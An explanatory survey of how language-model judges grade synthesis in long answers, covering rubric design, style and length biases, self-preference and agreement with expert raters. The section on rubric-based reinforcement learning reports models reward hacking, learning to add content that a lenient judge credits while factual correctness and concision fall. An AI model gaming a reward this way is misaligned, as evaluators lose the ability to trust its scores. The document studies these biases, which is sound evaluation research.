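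With a small model on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of correct and incorrect responses, the results were:

| Who wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| User | 36.2% |
| Linguist | 37.4% |
| AI researcher | 42.0% |
| Domain expert | 44.5% |
| Educator | 44.8% |
| General evaluator, five times | 45.1% |
| All five roles together | 55.1% |

Most of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because short rubrics often produce ties. More criteria would break more ties, but five rounds of general criteria didn't match the pooled roles. The pooled roles also did better with a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, at 74.8% compared with 67.8% for a single general rubric.

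Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates, reasoning that a quality several roles mention independently may be important. This is reasonable for judging accuracy, but for synthesis it risks rewarding the same linking phrases several times, especially as all five "professionals" are the same model with different instructions. Only one of the five is a domain expert. A question that combines engineering with economics needs at least two, because an engineer may not think of what people will build behind the wall.

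Model-written rubrics miss many requirements that people consider important. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and human rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen partly because the worse response was often longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. The difference would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, but a judge using a synthesis criterion has to tell B from C in cases like these.

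Much of the difficulty in writing criteria lies in requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. A walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest, even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Similarly, when a town asks only about flooding, a good answer about its sea wall should also consider new building behind it. Chen and colleagues report that model-written rubrics drift towards format and length instead of these unstated requirements, and may do more harm than having no rubric.

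*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports a seemingly more favourable result. When GPT-4o wrote criteria without examples, 80% to 100% of the distinct ones matched a human criterion on four datasets. This percentage doesn't show how many of the human criteria the model found, so a rubric that contained only "fluency" could score 100%. The figure also varied a lot between models, and was 33% for Qwen on biomedical summaries.

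Rubrics generated by newer methods still fall short of human ones. The best method in *Rubricon* (2026) reached an average correlation of 0.428 with human rubrics on four benchmarks. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that generated rubrics capture some of the broad intent of human ones but miss their finer detail, and the specific link between two fields is that kind of detail.

The same model can write rubrics that rank answers differently. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) generated three rubrics for each programming task, with almost the same average length and division of weight between categories. But scores for the same piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as when a judge reused one rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tests whether answers can exploit generated rubrics, in 27 of 45 hard cases the result for one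 rubric-writing model depended on which draft it produced. Running the judge several times with one rubric therefore misses the larger source of variation, which could be measured by generating several rubrics and reporting the range of scores.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reported that the text of a criterion helps predict whether an answer will meet it. They trained a classifier on criteria from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, without the answers, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance on both.

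This may not be a fault in the judge, because "gives a price" is easier to satisfy than "explains how the price depends on the local grid", so more answers should meet it. To separate difficulty from bias, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests on HealthBench. In the first, a model wrote one answer that met and one that violated each of 493 criteria, and the judge gave the two answers the expected opposite verdicts only 37.7% of the time. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, and the verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

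Those are poor results, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the test material. Some of the reversals may have failed despite manual checks, and Bagaria and colleagues don't claim to have established a cause. A weak judge might mark a synthesis criterion such as "integrates insights from several fields" as "met" almost regardless of the answer.

### When the rubric becomes a training reward

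A badly worded criterion puts answers in the wrong order in an evaluation, and in training it also changes the answers the model learns to write. A common training method has the model write several answers to one prompt, scores them, and makes those above the group's average more likely in future. Under a loose synthesis criterion with w = 5, adding a few linking phrases to answer A raises its score by 0.19. Correcting a factual error raises the score by the same amount, but adding a phrase is probably much easier to learn.

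*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

J = r + B + ε

The judge's score (J) combines the answer's true quality (r), the effect of the judge's bias (B) and random noise (ε). Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias favours the same features every time. Reward hacking occurs when training increases B instead of r.

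Mahmoud and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical and science questions. When GPT-4o-mini judged the medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. When the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B was the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The rubric was incomplete, so a better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After the model's medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The training taught the model to include more without making its answers better overall. This was a single run with a small model, and it didn't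 measure synthesis. But a criterion that rewards the mere presence of connections would create the same incentive.

Better weights and broader rubrics can improve the results of training. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, training with equal weights raised a 3-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 16.7% to 19.1%, while training with weights from pairwise comparisons raised it to 23.5%. Fu and colleagues started from the same model and raised its score on difficult medical conversations from 25.6% to 28.7% with a general rubric and to 32.1% with the pooled roles.

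*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. Removing 30% to 50% worked best. A variant drops similar criteria together, which would keep one of the three overlapping synthesis criteria from rewarding linking phrases while the other two were absent. But a loose criterion still rewards the wrong thing whenever it is present, so it needs rewriting even when dropout is used.

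### The case for weighting synthesis deliberately

A rubric without a synthesis criterion favours lists of facts. Suppose answer D gives correct facts about engineering, economics and ethics, then tells the town to "weigh these factors carefully". It earns all 21 points, for a score of 1.00. Answer C gets 0.90 because it skips ethics, even though C, unlike D, tells the town what to do and why.

With a strict synthesis criterion of weight w, D still has 21 points and C has 19 + w, so C moves ahead once w exceeds 2. At w = 5, C scores 0.92 and D scores 0.81. If a linking phrase were enough to meet the criterion, adding one to D would return it to a perfect score, so raising the weight helps only if the criterion requires sound reasoning.

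The weight should reflect how much the task needs integration, and the evaluator should set it before seeing any answers. For the sea wall, that means a mandatory weight of 4 or 5 on Sharma and colleagues' scale, since a recommendation that ignores future houses could badly underestimate the flood damage. The weight should be zero for the question about how deep the foundations must go. *BankerToolBench* had at least four experienced bankers agree on the criteria and weights for each task, and a question that spans several fields would need specialists from each.

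Evaluators can also publish the range of weights over which a ranking holds. With the strict criterion, A beats B at any weight, but C beats D only at weights above 2. A reader who would give synthesis a weight below 2 can then see that D would win.

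## When writing style earns the marks

A strict synthesis criterion denies answer B credit for its linking phrases only if the judge notices that they connect nothing. To find out what judges respond to, researchers rewrite a text without changing its content and see whether the score changes. If it does, the judge has a style bias. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) expresses the standard for an unbiased judge as an equation:

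E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is the question and its answer, s is the judge's score, and T is a rewrite that keeps the facts and the logic. E is the average over runs, since a judge may score the same text differently each time. A suitable T is hard to find because few rewrites change only the style.

### Features that can pass for synthesis

At least six features could make answer B look more integrated than it is:

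| Feature | Example | Evidence of an effect on judges |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | "This clearly establishes the need for a phased strategy" | Tested |
| Length | Each paragraph makes its point twice | Tested |
| Broad framing | "Coastal defence stands where nature meets society" | Tested, mostly in combination with other styles |
| A heading for each field | "Engineering", "Economics", "Ethics" | Tested only as part of formatting in general |
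| Linking phrases | "Building on these technical considerations" | Suspected |
| Analogies | "A seat belt for the town" | Suspected |

*Inside the Unfair Judge* comes closest to testing the effect of linking phrases. One of its rewrites adds explanatory or transitional phrases, which also lengthens the answer, so any effect could come from the phrases or the added length. The suspicion about linking phrases and analogies rests mainly on rubrics that reward them. D'Souza and colleagues include logical connectors in their integration scale, for example, and Wolfe and Haynes give credit for new metaphors.

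In the experiments on the other features, judges graded research ideas, papers and chatbot answers without a synthesis criterion. The results show what judges tend to reward, which may differ from what they would reward under a well-written criterion.

### Six hundred ideas in fifteen versions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, built a benchmark called SciStyleBench from 600 papers at two machine-learning conferences, in fields from biology to economics. Each paper supplied one research idea, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the variants. There are 15 versions of every idea:

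| Group | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Identity, Paraphrase, Plain Core | Nothing, the wording, or the removal of rhetoric |
| Style | Verbose, Grand Narrative, Overconfident, Novelty Emphasis, Application Framing | The presentation |
| Substance | Hollow, Flawed, Enriched | The content: support removed, logic weakened, or information added |
| Mixtures | Deceptive Hollow, Confident Flaw, Verbose Enriched, Ultimate Hype | Several of the above at once |

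Deceptive Hollow is the closest to answer B, since it wraps an idea without support in visionary language and claims of novelty.

The judge scores each version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings: with no other literature, with a fixed set of papers from the same field, and with 50 papers retrieved for that idea. In the last two settings, the judge gets only the papers' titles and abstracts.

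Three measures summarise the scores. The style bias index is the average, over all ideas and all five qualities, of:

|(S − P) − (R − P)|

S, P and R are the scores of the styled version, the plain version and the paraphrase. P cancels out, so the index is the average absolute difference between S and R. Suppose a grand narrative gets 7 and its paraphrase 6, while for the next idea the narrative gets 6 and the paraphrase 7. The index is 1, although the style has gained nothing on average. An erratic judge can therefore have a high index without favouring any style.

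The substance recognition rate is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the version with better content higher. Enriched versions should score above plain ones, and plain versions above hollow or flawed ones. The adversarial win rate is the share of pairs in which a plain version with strong content scores higher than a persuasively written version with weak content. Ties count as failures in both rates.

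A judge that gave every idea a 7 would have a perfect style bias index of 0, but it would also score 0 on the other two measures. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to this. Its index was only 0.078 when given the fixed set of papers, and it never scored the better version higher.

Ji and colleagues also built a style detector, a small model that reads an idea before the judge does. It tells the judge what style the text uses and how far that is from neutral, with an instruction such as not to reward rhetorical elaboration. The judge itself stays the same. The table shows the results for the four general-purpose judges without and with the detector, averaged over the three settings:

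| Judge | Style bias index (lower is better) | Substance recognition rate | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

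Without the detector, Qwen3.5-27B has the lowest style bias index but misses more than half of the differences in substance. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B has more than twice the index but recognises 80% of those differences, so an evaluator who chose a judge by the index alone would pick the wrong model.

The detector helped all four judges recognise substance. The style bias index rose for the two larger models, and the average fell only because of the two smaller ones. Asking the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring had little effect, with averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571 on the three measures.

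Providing literature can also lower the index for the wrong reason, by making the model less sensitive overall. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the retrieved papers, its index fell from 0.487 to 0.202, but its recognition rate also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40.

Ji and colleagues report results for groups of versions rather than for each version, so the effect of the grand narrative alone is unclear. Changes of style shifted an idea's rank by an average of 1.9 from the plain version, changes of substance by 2.9 and mixtures by 3.7. Substance mattered more than style, which is reassuring, but changing the style still replaced 15.9% of the ideas in the top 30. That matters if only those 30 get funding. Clarity scores moved more than scores for the other four qualities. Some of that movement is probably legitimate, since a verbose description can be less clear.

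DeepSeek-V3 may not always have kept the content fixed. Two people checked a sample and found the substance intact in 93.1% of 320 pairs, although the published breakdown covers only 240 pairs and averages 92.5%. The figure was 97.5% for paraphrases, 90% for grand narratives and 87.5% for Ultimate Hype, which combines three styles. The most heavily styled versions were the least faithful, so some of the measured style bias may be a fair reaction to altered content.

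### Confident tone

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested how tone affects reviews of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a confident tone and once in a hesitant one. Six models then reviewed the versions separately.

All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the hesitant one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version most, scoring it higher for 40% of the papers and the hesitant one higher for 6%, with ties for the rest. Its scores would have led to acceptance of only the confident version for 21% of the papers, and of only the hesitant version for 2.8%. GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score 72% of the time.

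Hesitant writing seems to lower scores more than confident writing raises them. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. In a further test with three reviewers, adding hedges such as "may" or "appears to" to confident papers lowered the scores every time, while adding emphatic words to hesitant papers didn't reliably raise them. But the hesitant versions were also much further from normal academic writing, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

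A hedge can also change the content. "The wall may reduce flooding" is a weaker claim than "the wall reduces flooding", and a reviewer could reasonably score it lower. The hesitant versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, the lowest of all the rewrites, and removing the hedging and emphatic expressions raised this to 0.935. Penalizing hedges is a problem for synthesis because a good answer often has to state how sure it is. If the forecast of 300 houses is uncertain, an answer that says so should not score lower than answer B, which proposes a "balanced, phased strategy" without hedging.

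The researchers also varied the range of vocabulary and sentence structure to imitate native and non-native writers of English. This made little difference until they told reviewers to put "substantial weight" on linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then gave the native-style version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the non-native version. A criterion that asks for smooth transitions might likewise create a style preference that the judge would not otherwise show.

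### Headings, bullets and bold type

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared plain prose with text formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The 50 pairs had the same content, and five judges from 2024 and 2025 saw each pair in both orders. Two people also chose the version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs:

| Who chose | Share choosing the formatted version |
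|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| Two people | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

The human figure is a weak basis for comparison. One of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could be as high as 70%. That is still well below the rates for the Gemini and Claude judges, but close to Llama's.

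One defence of the judges is that clear structure helps readers, and the results by topic give this some support. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted version every time. In creative writing, where headings are seldom useful, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Testing what people can do with each version would be better than asking which they like. In the sea wall example, council members could read one version and then say how many houses would make the buyout cheaper. If they found the answer faster or more often with the formatted version, the extra marks for readability would be fair.

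Those marks would still not count toward synthesis. A heading for each field suits answer B's separate paragraphs, but answer C's main point belongs under both "Engineering" and "Economics".

The size of a formatting bias may also depend on the answer's length. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), judges compared an answer with the same answer preceded by a single bullet, and their measured preference varied with length. A bias measured on short answers may therefore be a poor guide to the bias in a report of several thousand words.

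### Length

Longer answers often contain more, so an evaluator has to separate length from information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers without adding information by having GPT-4 reword a list and placing the reworded copy before the original. Judges that correctly called two identical answers a tie could still rate the lengthened answer as better.

Soumik tested both sides of the question. In 50 pairs, a model expanded a short answer without adding facts. In another 25, a program cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, which removed real information. The bias score for the first set is the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

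| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer when it adds no facts | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges favoured complete answers, but only three also favoured longer answers that added no new information. The first set is flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, so the longer answer wasn't always the padded one.

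*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared model judges' choices with human preferences on long-form answers, many of them from Reddit and Stack Exchange. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. The split was 248 to 184 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 232 to 199 for Llama 4 Scout. These results suggest a mild bias toward longer answers but don't prove one. If people had preferred the shorter answer in 59% of all pairs, a judge that made its mistakes at random would produce the same split as GPT-4o.

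People also reward some qualities that make answers longer. In a simple statistical model that predicted human choices from nine measures of quality, coherence and completeness were the strongest positive predictors. The model predicted the choices about as well as the judges did, at 68% compared with 69% for GPT-4o.

More information can mislead a judge even when length is not the cause. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), judges compared answers to questions about images. They were more than 65% accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was the wrong choice in half of them. A judge that favors more informative answers might prefer answer B because it covers an extra field, despite its mistake about storms.

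The evidence from research reports is weaker. Scores rose somewhat with length in ResearchRubrics, but Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) found almost no relationship across 800 reports in *DEER* (correlation −0.02). Their judge used 101 fixed rubric items and an expert-written list of what each report had to contain. Such a list may make padding less likely to raise a score. But a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a length bias, because long reports could gain marks for their length and lose as many for their errors.

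*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) sorted the mistakes that judges made on such reports. In 7.7% of cases, the judge had taken organisation, length or formatting for quality of content. Another 63.5% came from judging by features that weren't in the rubric. Some of those features may be stylistic too, but keeping judges to the rubric seems to matter more than correcting for length.

Telling a judge to penalise verbosity could also backfire. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Judges seem to rate verbosity mostly by length, so they might penalise a detailed synthesis as well as padding.

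### Judges that favour their own writing

A judge may also overrate text from its own model or model family, which researchers call self-preference. This is difficult to test by rewriting answers because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, one can't easily put an answer into another model's style without changing its quality.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas". They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

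On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, though the difference was usually within the margin of error. On programming tasks, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. When answers were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so a strong model's mistakes being harder to spot doesn't seem to fully explain it.

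A judge model's preference for its own answers can change a benchmark score substantially. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after adjusting for how leniently it scored all models. The gap for Gemma 3 4B was nearly 11 points, while the Llama judges showed no strong self-preference. The panel consisted of models, so these figures measure disagreement with other model judges, not with doctors.

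Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe faults. A loosely worded synthesis criterion leaves much to interpretation, so it is probably at risk too. The bias also grew with answer length on HealthBench and the programming tasks, so it may be worse for research reports, which are usually long.

The bias seems to come partly from judges recognizing their own answers. On the programming tasks, the open-weight judges had a ratio of 1.88 for answers they identified as their own and 0.72 for their own answers they failed to identify. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it. For GPT-5's programming answers, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.

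Other evidence suggests a much smaller problem. In *OPOR-Bench* (2025), which tests reports on online public opinion, DeepSeek-V3 raised its own average score by just 0.03 points and GPT-4o lowered its own by 0.02. Self-preference apparently depends on the judge and the task, so evaluators should measure it for each benchmark, especially DeepResearch Bench, which uses a Gemini judge and Gemini reference reports.

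### When a link is part of the reasoning

Some linking words are part of an answer's content. In "because a wall attracts new building, the expected damage will triple", the word "because" shows how the economics affects the engineering. Without it, the reader would have to guess how the two facts are connected, so a judge that rewards the word is rewarding synthesis. The phrase "building on these technical considerations" in answer B states no such connection, and the argument in the paragraph after it would be the same without it.

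An experiment could separate the two by grading answers B and C with and without general linking phrases, after correcting B's mistake about storms so that accuracy plays no part. Suppose the judge gives these scores for synthesis out of 10:

| | Without the phrases | With the phrases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Answer C | 7 | 8 | 1 |

C's extra point may be deserved or may be style bias, because the phrases may help a reader follow a real argument. B's three extra points are style bias, because B makes no connection that the phrases could clarify. The judge still ranks C first in both columns, but B with the phrases scores within a point of C without them.

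The same design would work for analogies, headings or broad framing. People who know the subject should check every rewrite, because a model asked to improve B's transitions might add the point about future houses, and B would then deserve its higher score.

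## How judge scores compare with expert assessments

Evaluators usually check whether a judge scores synthesis correctly by comparing its scores with those of experts. This works best when the experts agree, but they often disagree about how well an answer integrates different domains.

### How far people agree

In *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023), Stafford, Cousins and colleagues asked 12 university teachers to score online portfolios of student work with AAC&U's integrative learning rubric. All 12 had already taken a course on teaching integrative learning as the rubric defines it. They scored each portfolio from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including connections to disciplines and the transfer of knowledge to new situations.

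Half of the teachers, chosen at random, then learned to use the rubric in one-to-one sessions with a researcher. The other half learned in a three-hour group discussion. The table shows how often teachers with the same training gave exactly the same score to the 10 portfolios that everyone assessed:

| Scale | Individual training | Kappa | Group training | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 29.6% | 0.12 | 23.7% | 0.05 |
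| Four points | 51.3% | 0.35 | 44.7% | 0.26 |
| Three points | 73.5% | 0.60 | 67.3% | 0.51 |

This version of kappa assumes that people who guess would choose every level equally often. With five levels, they would match one time in five, so the first kappa is (0.296 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.12.

The teachers' agreement looks much better on the shorter scales, but Stafford and colleagues created those scales after the scoring by merging neighbouring levels, which turns some disagreements into agreements. They chose which levels to merge based on the most typical scores, so a large share of the scores may have ended up in one level. If 80% did, with 10% in each of the other two, two teachers assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 66% of the time. An agreement of 73.5% would then give a kappa of only 0.22.

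Group discussion made the teachers more confident in their scores without making them agree more. Each group had only six teachers, so the lower agreement figures don't prove that discussion does harm. The instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement, since a 0 could mean either poor work or too little evidence in the portfolio to judge it.

Boix Mansilla and colleagues' two raters agreed far more often than the teachers, in 83.5% of judgments, but they had written their rubric together and settled their early disagreements. Close agreement may require that much shared work. Experts hired for an afternoon to score a benchmark would probably agree at a rate closer to the teachers'.

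These figures also affect how much agreement to expect from a judge. If two experts give the same score 30% of the time, a judge that matches either of them 30% of the time does as well as another expert would. The judge could still be wrong, because all three could be responding to the length of the work.

### Fresh ratings and approved ones

Evaluators can ask an expert to score a report without seeing the judge's score, or show the expert that score and ask whether it is reasonable. The second method is quicker, but it makes the expert much more likely to agree with the judge.

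An expert's approval of 90% of a judge's scores is much weaker evidence than 90% agreement between scores the two gave separately. An expert who would score ten reports between 5 and 9, and who accepts any score within 2 points of her own, would approve every score from a judge that gives all ten reports a 7, even though that judge can't tell the best report from the worst. If she had scored the reports first, comparing the two sets of scores would have exposed the problem. Seeing the judge's score can also pull her own opinion towards it, especially if the judge gives a persuasive reason.

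### Studies that support judges

Four benchmarks report fairly good agreement between judges and fresh expert assessments.

For DeepScholar-Bench, which tests how well systems write the related-work section of a paper, Patel and colleagues recruited 11 doctoral students in computer science from four North American universities. The students made more than 300 judgments. They chose the better organised of two sections or called them similar, marked individual facts as vital, acceptable or irrelevant, and sorted references into important and unimportant. The benchmark's judges agreed with the students more than 70% of the time on each task.

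That figure isn't corrected for chance. If two labels each apply half the time, 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40, which is below McHugh's minimum of 0.60. The tasks also leave out much of what "knowledge synthesis" suggests. A student who marks a fact as vital assesses the fact, not whether a section used it to reach a conclusion.

To test the grading method in *DEER*, Han and colleagues had two experts in the relevant subject independently rate each of 45 reports. Five judge models then graded the same reports with four sets of instructions, each adding to the one before. The last column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among the judge models. An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

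| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs of reports | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Plus broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| Plus 101 detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Plus expert guidance for each task | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% | |

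With the 101 rubric items, the judges' correlation with experts was almost the same as with a single overall rating, and the judges agreed less with one another. The big improvement came from the guidance, a specialist's list of what a good report on that particular question should contain. The judges seem to have mostly lacked knowledge of the subject, which a longer list of general qualities can't provide.

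For the sea wall, such guidance might include the point that new houses behind the wall will raise the expected damage. A judge could then check whether an answer includes that point and how it affects the recommendation. But whoever writes the guidance has to know enough about both engineering and economics to include it.

Huang and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality on a scale from 1 to 10. The reports came from six systems answering the same 12 questions. For each question, the researchers compared the experts' average ranking of the six reports with the ranking from *DRBench Pro*. The average rank correlation was 0.78 for breadth, 0.81 for depth and 0.83 for overall quality. With six reports, the correlation is 0.83 if the benchmark swaps the experts' first place with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth.

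This result owes a lot to how the benchmark combines the judge's verdicts. When Huang and colleagues instead scored each report by the share of criteria it met, using the same verdicts, the overall correlation fell to 0.60. A judge can therefore be right about most individual criteria and still rank the reports poorly if the formula for the total is wrong.

They also compared 3,695 individual verdicts from 12 reports with labels that people had reviewed. As in ResearchRubrics, agreement was higher with two possible verdicts (macro F1 of 0.89) than with three (0.81). If the reviewers started from labels that a model had proposed, their review was closer to approving those labels than to rating independently. Either way, the labels concern coverage rather than synthesis.

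### As good as another expert

The most favourable recent result for judges comes from work on generating research ideas. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a database of findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers to help models propose new research. Its prompts encourage a model to connect findings within or across fields, so judging the proposals takes some of the same skills as judging synthesis.

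Three experts scored 72 proposals on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them: contribution, importance, soundness, overall quality and two kinds of novelty. Averaged over the six, the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest of the five judges, at 0.43. Stronger models agreed better with the experts, which suggests that results from old judges may understate what current ones can do.

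Whether GPT-6 Astra really did as well as another expert depends on what its scores were compared with. An average of several people's ratings is steadier than one person's, because some of their individual quirks cancel out, so it is easier to correlate with. If the experts' ratings are equally spread out, the expected correlation between a new expert and the average is:

R = r / √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

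Here r is the correlation between any two experts and k is the number of experts in the average. With r = 0.57 and k = 3, R is about 0.67. If the judge's 0.59 is its correlation with the three experts' average, the judge did a little worse than a fourth expert would have. If 0.59 is the average of its correlations with each expert, the judge did about as well as a fourth expert. The same effect could explain why *DEER*'s judges agreed with the experts on pairs of reports more often than the experts agreed with each other.

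Agreement was lowest on soundness, both among the experts and for every judge. It was also the only quality on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. This is a concern for synthesis because the grader has to decide whether a combination of ideas is sound, as with the answer that treated a sea wall like a vaccine.

Liu and colleagues conclude from a further test that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed a proposal is, which may help explain why soundness is difficult to judge. They had a model expand short proposals into detailed research plans while keeping the core idea fixed. For proposals from their multi-agent system, the two judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while importance scores fell slightly and contribution scores changed by no more than 0.14 points. Some of the increase in soundness may be deserved,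 because the model could look up more evidence while writing the plan, and a fuller argument may leave fewer gaps. But a judge that can't detect a gap in a short argument may also miss one after the argument is expanded.

These four benchmarks reasonably support using judges to grade organisation, coverage, overall quality and the merit of research ideas. Agreement on synthesis could be lower, since people and judges in ResearchRubrics disagreed slightly more often on synthesis criteria than on most others.

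### Where judges and experts part

Language-model judges agree less with experts when the sample includes work by people as well as by models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compares research questions written by models with questions taken from real papers. The judges rated the models' questions as highly novel when scoring them alone, and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons. Subject experts preferred the questions from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

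This needn't contradict the good result for GPT-6 Astra. That model wrote all 72 proposals in the expert comparison, so a general preference for model-written ideas would have raised every score without affecting the correlation. An evaluator can detect such a preference only if the sample includes work by people.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI judges rate AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. The judges differed from experts mainly in scoring almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while experts scored weak ideas harshly. The judges agreed most with experts on how likely a hypothesis was to be true. Direct comparisons improved their novelty judgments, but only to scores between 0.53 and 0.61, and their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

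A judge that avoids low scores is a particular problem for a synthesis criterion. If answer B gets 7 out of 10 for placing three fields side by side and answer C gets 8 for combining two, the ranking is right, but B appears to have nearly succeeded. A rule that accepts any report scoring 7 or more would accept B.

### Explicit structure and new information

*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 paper for the ICLR machine-learning conference, is the study most directly relevant to synthesis. It tests whether people who work in the field also see the improvements that judges see in synthesised text.

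The researchers used 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy. A baseline system analysed the documents with a single prompt. The alternative was a pipeline of structured prompts based on four operations from research on human thinking:

- **Assumption excavation** brings out what the documents take for granted.
- **Absence detection** looks for what they leave out.
- **Pattern induction** draws general patterns from particular cases.
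- **Dialectical challenge** argues against the conclusions reached so far.

This is close to what many people would want from a good synthesis. All three families of judges scored the pipeline's analyses higher, by the following ranges:

| Judge | Advantage of the structured pipeline |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% to 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2, through Codex | 9.4% to 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6% to 26.9% |

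Four experts then compared the analyses without knowing which system had written them. Two preferred the baseline because it was more concrete and more careful about facts. One preferred the pipeline for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

Judges and experts disagreed most about assumptions. The judges scored this as the pipeline's best category, but the experts who preferred the baseline thought the pipeline stated things everyone in the field already knew. The abstract attributes the gap to judges rewarding a text for making the implicit explicit, whereas practitioners want information they don't already have. Specialists leave things unsaid mostly because their colleagues know them, so a system that searches specialist documents for unstated assumptions will tend to find common knowledge, which a judge then scores as insight.

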